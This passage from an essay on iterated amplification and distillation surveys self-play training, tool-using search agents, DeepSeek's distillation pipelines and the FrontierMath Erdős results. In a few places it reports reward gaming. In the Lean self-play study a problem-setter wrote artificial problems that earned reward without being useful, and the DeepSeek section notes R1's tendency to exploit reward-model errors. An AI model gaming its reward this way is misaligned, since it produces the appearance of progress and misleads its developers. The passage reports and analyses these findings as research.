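R-Zero's figures allow a rough estimate with a newer model. On the first batch of problems, the base model's answers were right 48% of the time, and the labels chosen by voting among its answers were right 79% of the time, a gap of 31 points. On the second batch, the Solver from round 1 scored 53% and the labels 69%. On the third, the Solver from round 2 scored 45% and the labels 63%. The gap roughly halved after the first round, to 16 and then 18 points. After round 3, the Solver scored 50.5% on the third batch, so training had closed only part of that gap. Each figure comes from 200 problems, with GPT-4o's answers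 taken as correct, so a difference of a few points means little. The filter had also selected problems on which the ten answers were divided, which probably makes voting look more useful than it would be on ordinary problems.

When a noticeable share of a model's answers is wrong, the model can learn from its own attempts only as far as something in the training loop can separate good attempts from bad ones. The backwards addition model improved for dozens of rounds without any such check, but almost all of its answers were right, so it had few bad ones to learn from.

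### Telling good problems from bad

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, from a group at Stanford, shows that self-play can level off even with a nearly perfect checker, so wrong labels are not the whole difficulty. The checker is the compiler for Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and it accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

The problem-setter was supposed to write problems of intermediate difficulty that would help the solver with a fixed set of hard theorems. Without extra guidance, it learned to write long, artificial statements instead, and eventually more than 80% of its problems asked for a proof that one thing *or* another was true. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward, and the compiler checked the proofs correctly, but practicing on them did little to help the solver with the original theorems.

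The researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved theorem. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty to get the problem-setter's reward, so a hard problem with a low Guide score received almost no reward. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean and ran it for 200 rounds on 3,323 theorems, during which it kept solving new ones. In fewer than 80 rounds, its solve rate passed the limit that a fitted curve predicts for the best ordinary reinforcement learning. A curve fitted the same way to its own results predicts an eventual solve rate 7% higher than that limit.

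By the end, the smaller model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could in four attempts each. But it had a large advantage, because it made 6.3 million attempts during training, or about 1,900 per theorem. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer and more relevant to IDA, because it suggests that good invented problems can keep a model improving after practice on a fixed set stops helping. However, the Guide's judgement depended partly on people. During a long trial run, the researchers read invented problems, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize them. People might need to step in again if the model found a new way to cheat.

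Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which such a loop would keep growing. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the trained prover meets certain guarantees, a problem-setter that moves at random between linked theorems is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose a way to choose more varied theorems, because experiments had produced the same artificial complexity.

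Self-made problems can also become repetitive without anyone noticing. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, but *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that this leaves the Challenger free to return to old problems in later rounds, or to test the same reasoning skill in different words. Wang and colleagues tried to detect this by training a small language model on the text of one round and measuring how well it predicts the next. Their measure is

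$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

where 𝒟_t is the text of round t and ℓ̄ is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on round t−1. A value near zero means that the new round contains little that wasn't in the last one. In their 15-round run, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak, and stopping when it stayed low raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. It is better as an alarm than as a target, since random nonsense would also be hard to predict and would score as new.

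Several groups have tried to restart the loop by adding material from outside it. Wang and colleagues gained another 2.1 points on average in mathematics by adding outside problems similar to ones the model had failed. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gave the Challenger a few human-written examples in each round and mixed human examples into the Solver's training, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score 3.0 points above R-Zero's. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, in a self-play coding task, that progress depends on each round supplying more that the model can learn. It recommends enlarging the model and its computing budget as the rounds go on, and having the model seek new information and sources of tasks.

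## Agents that use tools: adding information from outside the model

A language model that trains only on its own text eventually stops gaining anything new from it. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database, gets new material almost every time it uses one. If it searches for the director of a film, the name in the search result is added to the text it works from, whether or not the model could have produced it without searching.

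Tools can therefore amplify a model a lot. But M0 and M1 can both use the same search engine, so an IDA loop continues only if M1 can do more with it than M0 could. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by extending pass@k to agents.

### More attempts or more rounds

Zhai and colleagues' measure, PASS@(k,T), is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly in at least one of k separate attempts, with at most T rounds of interaction per attempt. A round is one tool call and its result. They estimate the measure with the ordinary pass@k formula, applied separately at each T. At T = 0 the agent has no tool, so the measure is the same as pass@k.

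The two limits matter for different reasons. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the agent has to learn the director's name before it can look that person up. With T = 1, a hundred attempts produce a hundred first searches, and the agent can't use the result of one attempt in another. With T = 2, it can put the name from the first result into its second query. Longer reasoning can't replace that second search, because extra thinking at each step doesn't collect any new information (*Thinking vs. Doing*, 2025).

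Extra attempts make up for missing search rounds more often than this example suggests. With only one search per attempt, an untrained agent still answered 67 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts. It may have guessed the missing name or found the final paragraph directly, since each question came with only ten paragraphs to search.

### Three agents and 300 questions

Zhai and colleagues compared three agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The base agent received only instructions for using the search tool. The second trained on 200 expert examples, which the researchers built from annotations marking the paragraphs that held the evidence. The third trained with GRPO on the same 200 questions and earned a reward only when its final answer was right.

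The test had 100 questions in each of three groups. The agents could not use a tool on the mathematics problems, which served as a control because neither trained agent had practiced mathematics. Comparison questions need two independent look-ups, while bridge questions, like the one about the film director, need two in sequence.

In mathematics, the reinforcement-trained agent solved 84 problems within 64 attempts, the same number as the base agent, with three gained and three lost. On comparison questions it gained five and lost one, which took it from 82 to 86. The agent trained on examples reached 85, so reinforcement learning had no clear advantage there. The bridge questions separated the agents more:

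| Agent | 1 attempt, up to 5 searches | 64 attempts, up to 5 searches | 64 attempts, 1 search | 64 attempts, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 77% | 67% | 3% |
| Trained on examples | 27.4% | 73% | 54% | 20% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 33.5% | 81% | 71% | 9% |

The base agent was slightly ahead on a single attempt, but the reinforcement-trained agent led by 0.6 points at four attempts, 1.5 at 16 and 4 at 64. In the Tsinghua study, by contrast, the trained model starts ahead and the base model overtakes it with more attempts.

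The four-point lead is only four questions, though, with five gained and one lost. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The mathematics group also gives a sense of the noise, because the agent trained on search examples solved five more problems there than the base agent and lost none, although nothing in its training should have helped.

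Pooling the comparison and bridge questions gives ten gains and two losses, a split that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two trained agents is also stronger. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine bridge questions that the example-trained agent missed, while the reverse happened only once. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. But each agent came from a single training run, and the results varied during the run. After 850 of the 1,000 steps, the reinforcement-trained agent solved 78 bridge questions and 83 comparison questions, just one more than the base agent in each group. Zhai and colleagues report confidence intervals that support their conclusion, but they resampled only the attempts and kept the questions and trained agents fixed, so the intervals leave out most of this uncertainty.

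They also say that the base agent can't answer the new questions however many attempts it gets, which is too strong. An agent that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 5%, and both agents' curves were still rising at 64 attempts. In the Tsinghua study, some curves crossed only after hundreds of attempts. Reinforcement learning also lowered first-attempt accuracy on the bridge questions, which is odd because that is what it rewards. The training may have been light. It made ten passes through its questions, whereas most of the Tsinghua group's losses came later in a run of about 29 passes.

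### How a tool's answer changes the next step

There is a good reason to expect training to do more for agents than for models that answer from memory. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen by round t, a_t its next action and o_{t+1} the tool's response. If π is the agent's policy and P describes how the tool responds, the probability of a whole attempt is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

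Training changes only π. But a different action brings back a different response, so the agent makes its next choice from a different h.

Suppose a question needs three look-ups in sequence, and the base agent writes a useful query 10% of the time at each. It succeeds in one attempt in a thousand, so the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 6%. If training raises the rate to 50% per look-up, the agent succeeds in one attempt in eight, and at least one of 64 attempts almost always succeeds. The trained agent regularly reads a third page that the base agent would hardly ever have opened. The earlier argument about reliable steps applies here too, but the tool also supplies facts that the model could not have produced.

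Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make the point about facts formally. They imagine a solution that contains the m-bit output of a random function. A model with a tool that computes the function can just call it. The same model without the tool has to guess, so its probability of writing the solution is lower by a factor of

$$2^{-m}$$

For 256 bits, this is about one in 10⁷⁷. They also argue, more practically, that a program that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out the checks in words would overflow any model's context window.

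Their proof compares a model that has a tool with the same model without one, so it shows that tools amplify a model, but not that training makes an agent better at using them. The starting model still limits which actions training can reinforce. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that rewarding the final outcome did not reinforce successful calls to the harder tools, because the starting agent never made a successful call to them.

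Zhai and colleagues found that on all five newly solved bridge questions, the base agent's first search had already returned the right intermediate name. The base agent then rephrased its first question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The reinforcement-trained agent copied the right name from the result. It also kept its searches varied, averaging 45 different sequences of queries in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base agent and 15 for the agent trained on examples. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies the base agent already had. In this study, that shift was enough for the agent to solve new questions within the budget of 64 attempts.

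### A broader test, and a dependence on time

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, repeated the comparison on five benchmarks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and three training algorithms. The trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. On one benchmark, the agents solved programming problems and could revise a submitted program after seeing its unit test results. The Tsinghua group had found that base models overtook trained ones on code when each attempt was a single answer, so feedback within an attempt may explain the difference.

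This is much better evidence than a lead of four questions, but it is conditional. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, with eight attempts per task. FrozenLake is a grid path-finding game, BFCL tests calls to software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

| Benchmark | Quarter of the rounds: before | Quarter of the rounds: after | All rounds: before | All rounds: after |
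|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 rounds) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming (10 rounds) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL (24 rounds) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10 rounds) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With few rounds, training made the agent worse on all four. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained agent acted better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the FrozenLake ones. When the researchers introduced an error beforehand, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Training had mostly improved the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also reports better error recovery after reinforcement learning, although recovery remained the agent's weakest skill.

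In the earlier 20-step example, each step had to become more reliable, but an agent can also complete long tasks by recovering from failures. Suppose every step still fails half the time, but the agent notices each failure and tries again. With 20 rounds, it finishes 20 steps about once in a million attempts, as before. With 30 rounds it succeeds about 5% of the time, and with 50 rounds about 94%. Such an agent needs a tool that reveals each failure and extra rounds in which to retry.

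An agent that relies on recovering from its mistakes is a poor choice where they can't be undone, as in some financial operations. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the round limit during training. This raised the programming score in the table from 31.5% to 45.5% at a quarter of the rounds, slightly above the untrained model, and did not lower the score at the full limit.

They also offer a likelihood analysis to explain the wider coverage. On command-line tasks, the base model gave the trained agent's individual actions probabilities not much lower than those it gave its own. Over a whole successful attempt, however, the trained model gave the text a probability about 10⁹⁹ times as high as the base model did. As with o4-mini's program, that number applies only to one exact wording, so the count of solved tasks is better evidence.

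### Learning the strategy or learning the facts

In ordinary distillation, M1 has to learn whatever made Amp(M0) better. When the improvement comes from a search engine, M1 can learn how to find and use facts without memorizing them.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained small models this way. A 32-billion-parameter teacher answered questions by searching Wikipedia and running code, and each of its attempts alternated between reasoning r, an action a and an observation o from the tool. For a question x, the student minimizes

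$$-\sum_{t}\log p_S(r_t,a_t\mid x,\tau_{<t})$$

where p_S is the probability the student assigns and τ_{<t} is everything earlier in the attempt, including the observations. The sum has no term for predicting o. To work out what $100 of Apple stock bought in 2010 was worth in 2020, the student learns to look up the prices and run the calculation, and it never has to memorize a price. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on these attempts did better on average than a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the teacher's written reasoning alone. The teacher was a larger model, so this wasn't a round of IDA, but M0 with tools could teach M1 by the same method.

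A model can even learn a search strategy without outside facts. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes SSRL, a method in which a model searches its own memory during training and uses a real search engine only afterwards.

A model's score without the tool can rise even if the model hasn't absorbed new facts. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the base agent solved 6% of comparison questions without search, and the agent trained on examples solved 67%. The test questions weren't in its training data, and the training left out the text of the search results. A comparison question usually names both candidate answers, so the trained agent had probably just become more willing to answer without searching. Training can also make stored facts easier to recall. According to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*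 (2025), practice on rare facts helped a model recall common ones that it had stored but couldn't previously retrieve.

Moving facts into the model takes a separate step. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took correct answers that relied on searches, had another model rewrite them as reasoning without any search, and trained the agent on the result. The agent made 42.9% fewer searches than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training also rewarded it for searching less, so the reduction doesn't measure how much it had memorized. *RING* (2026) instead trains the model on the whole collection of documents first, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to recall them.

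The choice affects how a loop could improve over further rounds. A search strategy works on questions about any subject, but training on one kind of question soon leaves no more strategy to learn. Neither the base agent nor the reinforcement-trained one gained much from more than two searches, because a bridge question needs only two. Further rounds would need questions that take more searches, just as the addition model needed longer sums. Memorizing facts instead reduces the number of searches a question needs. If M1 already knows who directed Film X, it can use its first search to look up the director, and two searches then answer a question that used to take three. The item-shuffling model progressed the same way, but here the shortcut works only for facts M1 has memorized. Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues amplified the trained agent and distilled the result again, so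 whether these gains continue into another round is untested.

The tool also limits what an agent can learn. A search engine returns only what somebody has already written, so an agent that has mastered the documents it searches can learn nothing more from them. Running a program or an experiment can produce a result that nobody has recorded, so a training loop that includes such runs can keep adding new information for as long as its developers can pay for them.

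## How laboratories train new models on the work of earlier ones

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer Gwern claimed that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to produce training data for its successor, o3. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer after a long search, a developer can cut the dead ends from the transcript and train o3 on what remains. That would be IDA at the scale of a large company, with the long search as the amplification and training on the cleaned-up transcripts as the distillation.

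Gwern expected laboratories to prefer training new models on the work of earlier ones over letting one model search for longer, because extra search helps a lot at first and then levels off. Beyond that point, a smarter model improves the search more than extra time does, as in the Hex experiment.

Gwern was guessing about OpenAI from the outside, and soon added that until training on one kind of problem clearly helped with very different ones, the method might raise benchmark scores once and then leave progress at its old pace. Other readers asked where the feedback would come from on tasks with neither a winner, as in Go, nor an answer key. Gwern replied that a developer could accept any route to the right answer at first and require a proper one later. A thousand attempts might contain one useful transcript if only the final answer has to be right, but none if every step has to be a valid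 formal proof.

Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) argues that a model can gain from training on its own output because that output can carry extra computation. The essay responds to an objection based on the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data can't add information about its source. Everything in the game records of a strong chess program follows from the rules of chess, yet a model trained on those records learns to play well without searching. Selection also adds a little information, at most 10 bits for picking the best of 1,024 samples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

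DeepSeek's technical reports show, at least in part, whether a real laboratory has gone through this loop more than once.

### R1 and V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples. An internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, generated the reasoning for examples in mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't train V3 on them directly.

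To train V3, DeepSeek first trained an expert model for each subject. The expert's training data paired each problem with an ordinary response, and again with R1's response and an instruction to reflect and check its work. Several hundred steps of reinforcement learning then combined the two styles, until the expert's responses showed R1's patterns without the instruction. DeepSeek sampled responses from the experts, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned V3's base model on them for two passes, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning.

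V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 16.7% for its predecessor, V2.5. But V3 also had a much better base model. Before any distillation from R1, that base model scored 61.6% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 43.4% for V2's.

If DeepSeek trained that internal R1 from V3's base, then V3 learned from an amplified version of itself, as IDA requires. If R1 came from an older base, it was a separate teacher, though hardly stronger than V3 in the way that R1 was stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model in the Tsinghua study. In either case, V3 went through one round of distillation from R1.

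The version of R1 that DeepSeek released a month later did start from V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among the model's answers raised it to 86.7%.

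R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times, while the Tsinghua group's run went through a much smaller set about 29 times and lost most of its coverage late. R1-Zero therefore had far less chance to lose coverage by overfitting to particular problems. However, its scores of 77.9% and 86.7% measure reliability rather than coverage.

R1 itself went through something closer to two rounds. DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran reinforcement learning. It then sampled responses, kept the acceptable ones, added data on writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned again. A second run of reinforcement learning followed, lasting 1,700 steps. The teacher for the middle stage was the model's own trained version, so the loop did close. (Ring-Zero later followed a similar sequence at a trillion parameters.)

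However, DeepSeek used much of the second round to make R1 readable, helpful and harmless, as well as training it further in reasoning, so a difference in scores between the two rounds would reflect several aims. V3 also judged pairs of answers, four times each, to produce 66,000 comparisons for training a reward model that scored helpfulness. DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training R1 could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Reasoning tasks kept their rule-based checks throughout.

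### Specialists that train a general model

By late 2025, DeepSeek had made this a regular production method. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, coding with tools and searching with tools. Each specialist started from the same V3.2 base model and was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in its own subject. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which was trained for thousands more steps of reinforcement learning on all the subjects together. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

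The teachers here are specialists trained from the same base model as the student. Each is an amplified form of that model, so the first half of the process is a proper round of IDA. According to DeepSeek, the student was only marginally worse than the specialists, and later reinforcement learning closed the gap. Distillation therefore lost very little, which is necessary for repeated rounds to work. But catching up with the specialists only recovers what the first round gained, and a second round would have to make the student better than them.

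Earlier models also helped make the practice material. Agents running on V3.2 wrote search questions, proposed answers and checked them. Others turned software bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub into exercises, each with tests to confirm that the known fix worked. Another agent invented tasks such as planning a three-day trip within a complicated budget, wrote a program to check solutions, and gradually made the tasks harder. Altogether, the agents produced about 85,000 tasks.

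DeepSeek kept only the invented tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. This uses pass@k to filter the training set. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing the filter, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The remaining tasks weren't easy. On a random sample of 50, an earlier version of V3.2 solved 12%, and the best competing model solved 62%.

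The filter removes the problems that would test whether reinforcement learning can reach beyond the base model. Developers have a good reason to use it, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The filter could also help a loop, because if DeepSeek invented new tasks for each new model and filtered them again, harder tasks would pass the filter as the models got stronger, much as Zhang and colleagues recommended.

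The 2026 successor changed the distillation step. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists by roughly the same method, then replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*. In ordinary distillation, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. The quantity to reduce is

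$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is specialist i, w_i is the weight given to that specialist, and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

AlphaGo Zero's search improved along with the network that learned from it, but DeepSeek's specialists finish training before the student learns from them. Once the student matches them, it can learn nothing more from this stage, and a new round would need new specialists trained from the student.

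The formula could also narrow the student's range. If a specialist splits its probability evenly between two good ways to continue and the student only ever uses one, the penalty is ln 2 (about 0.69). It would be infinite if the formula compared the two models in the opposite direction. A perfect student would still copy both approaches, because that brings the penalty to zero, but an imperfect one can drop an approach for a fairly small penalty. Finding out whether V4 lost coverage this way would require a test at large k.

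V4 also judges its own work on tasks without a simple check. DeepSeek gives the model a list of criteria, has it score attempts, and uses reinforcement learning to improve both the scoring and the answers. DeepSeek says this needs little human annotation and gives highly robust scores. If so, the verifier would improve from round to round, as *AI 2027* forecast for subjective work. But DeepSeek is assessing its own model, and in the earlier self-training experiments, models that judged their own answers soon stopped finding their mistakes.

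DeepSeek trains on selected model output but is much warier of output that nobody has selected. When it collected web pages for V4's pretraining, it filtered out text that looked mass-produced by machines, to reduce the risk of model collapse. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that filtering by success kept self-training going while random filtering did not.

For V4, DeepSeek restarted the loop with a new base model, pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, instead of continuing from V3.2's weights, although it could reuse V3.2's data, tasks and methods. DeepSeek also added tool-use data before post-training began, and this data probably included records of models doing tasks. If developers train a base model on such records, it already contains results from earlier rounds, so describing the loop as "limited by the base model" means somewhat less.

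### Why better models don't settle the question

DeepSeek's models improved quickly over these generations, but several of their ingredients improved at the same time. The table compares V3.2 with the two sizes of V4. MATH tests the base models, and IMOAnswerBench tests the finished ones on olympiad-level problems. The token figures are the limits on the context window, which holds both the question and the model's reasoning.

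| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Base model, MATH | 60.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| Finished model, IMOAnswerBench, 128,000 tokens | 78.3% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| Finished model, IMOAnswerBench, 384,000 tokens | | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| Finished model, IMOAnswerBench, no extended reasoning | | 41.9% | 35.3% |

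V4-Pro beats V3.2 by about 10 points with the same window, but it is more than twice the size and has a better base model. V4-Pro's score also more than doubles when it reasons at length. Longer reasoning has a similar but smaller effect on V3.2. Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2 that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning and penalized less for long answers, scored 84.5% using 45,000 tokens per answer, compared with 27,000 for the standard version.

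V4-Flash is the more informative case. Its base model is less than half the size of V3.2's and scores slightly lower on MATH, but the finished model is almost seven points better with the same window. This is some evidence that post-training improved between the two, but DeepSeek also changed the pretraining data, and a short test like MATH may not measure what makes a base model easy to train further. All the scores are for single attempts, so they don't directly measure coverage.

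In the rough calculation from METR's data, task length grew 7.8-fold from GPT-4 to o1 with one attempt and 6.3-fold with eight. This calculation has the same problem, although it at least includes results for several attempts.

If GPT-4 were M0 and o1 were M1, Amp(M1) would be far ahead of Amp(M0). Allowing eight attempts instead of one multiplied GPT-4's task length by 4.8 and o1's by 3.9, so o1 still gained nearly as much from amplification. The person who made the calculation estimated that if reinforcement learning alone had produced the growth, the improvement with eight attempts would have been barely half as large as with one.

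But the two models may not share a base, and the calculation's author called it a quick and dirty check. It used the models that did best with one attempt, while a proper version would use those that did best with eight. The gap between 7.8 and 6.3 might be noise. Claude 3.7 also did worse than o1 with eight attempts, even though it was newer.

A company could separate the causes by running two rounds from a fixed base model, but companies that release products have little reason to do so. They improve the base model, the reinforcement learning and the reasoning budget together because users benefit from all three.

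### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which reports how five models did on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Most came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogs Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program could check the result.

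Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

This design is much like the fair test of an IDA loop. Every model had the same problems, tools, budget and verifier, so the scores compare whole amplified systems. Nobody had published a solution to any of the problems, so no model could have memorized one.

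A difference of two problems is small, but Astra's repeated attempts make luck an unlikely explanation. It solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. The evidence about any single older model is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol would miss both problems a quarter of the time even if it had an even chance on each. But all four of the other models missed both, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if each had an even chance on each problem.

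Epoch AI also gave Astra larger budgets and tried different setups, which brought its total to five solved problems. Every solution to the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384, which was over the official limit, so more attempts within that limit would not have produced those solutions. As with the search agents, the length of an attempt mattered as well as the number of attempts. Astra failed on all the other problems, most of which it tried two to five times. The whole effort cost more than $220,000.

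Part of Astra's lead could come from skill in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, often because Lean's library lacks some standard result. Epoch AI gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem, where an OpenAI model's 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of code to write in Lean. If GPT-5.6 Sol had good ideas that it couldn't formalize within $300, the test would understate its mathematical ability.

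A solution to an open problem also need not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. The skeptics who accepted that reliable steps compound could therefore accept these results too, and explain them as long chains of moves that earlier models could already make. Mathematicians will need some time to judge whether that describes the five solutions.

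The number of solved problems has since grown quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A release like this shows that a system can solve the problems, but not how many it tried or what each one cost. Partly for this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom built their test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

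Together, the Erdős results are good evidence that the best AI systems can now solve problems that earlier ones couldn't at the same budget, but they don't show what caused the improvement. Astra may have had a better base model than GPT-5.6 Sol, more reinforcement learning, better use of long attempts, or training data that earlier models wrote. Outsiders would need to know whether the two models share a base and how much Astra learned from its predecessors' work before crediting the gain to a loop like the one Gwern described.
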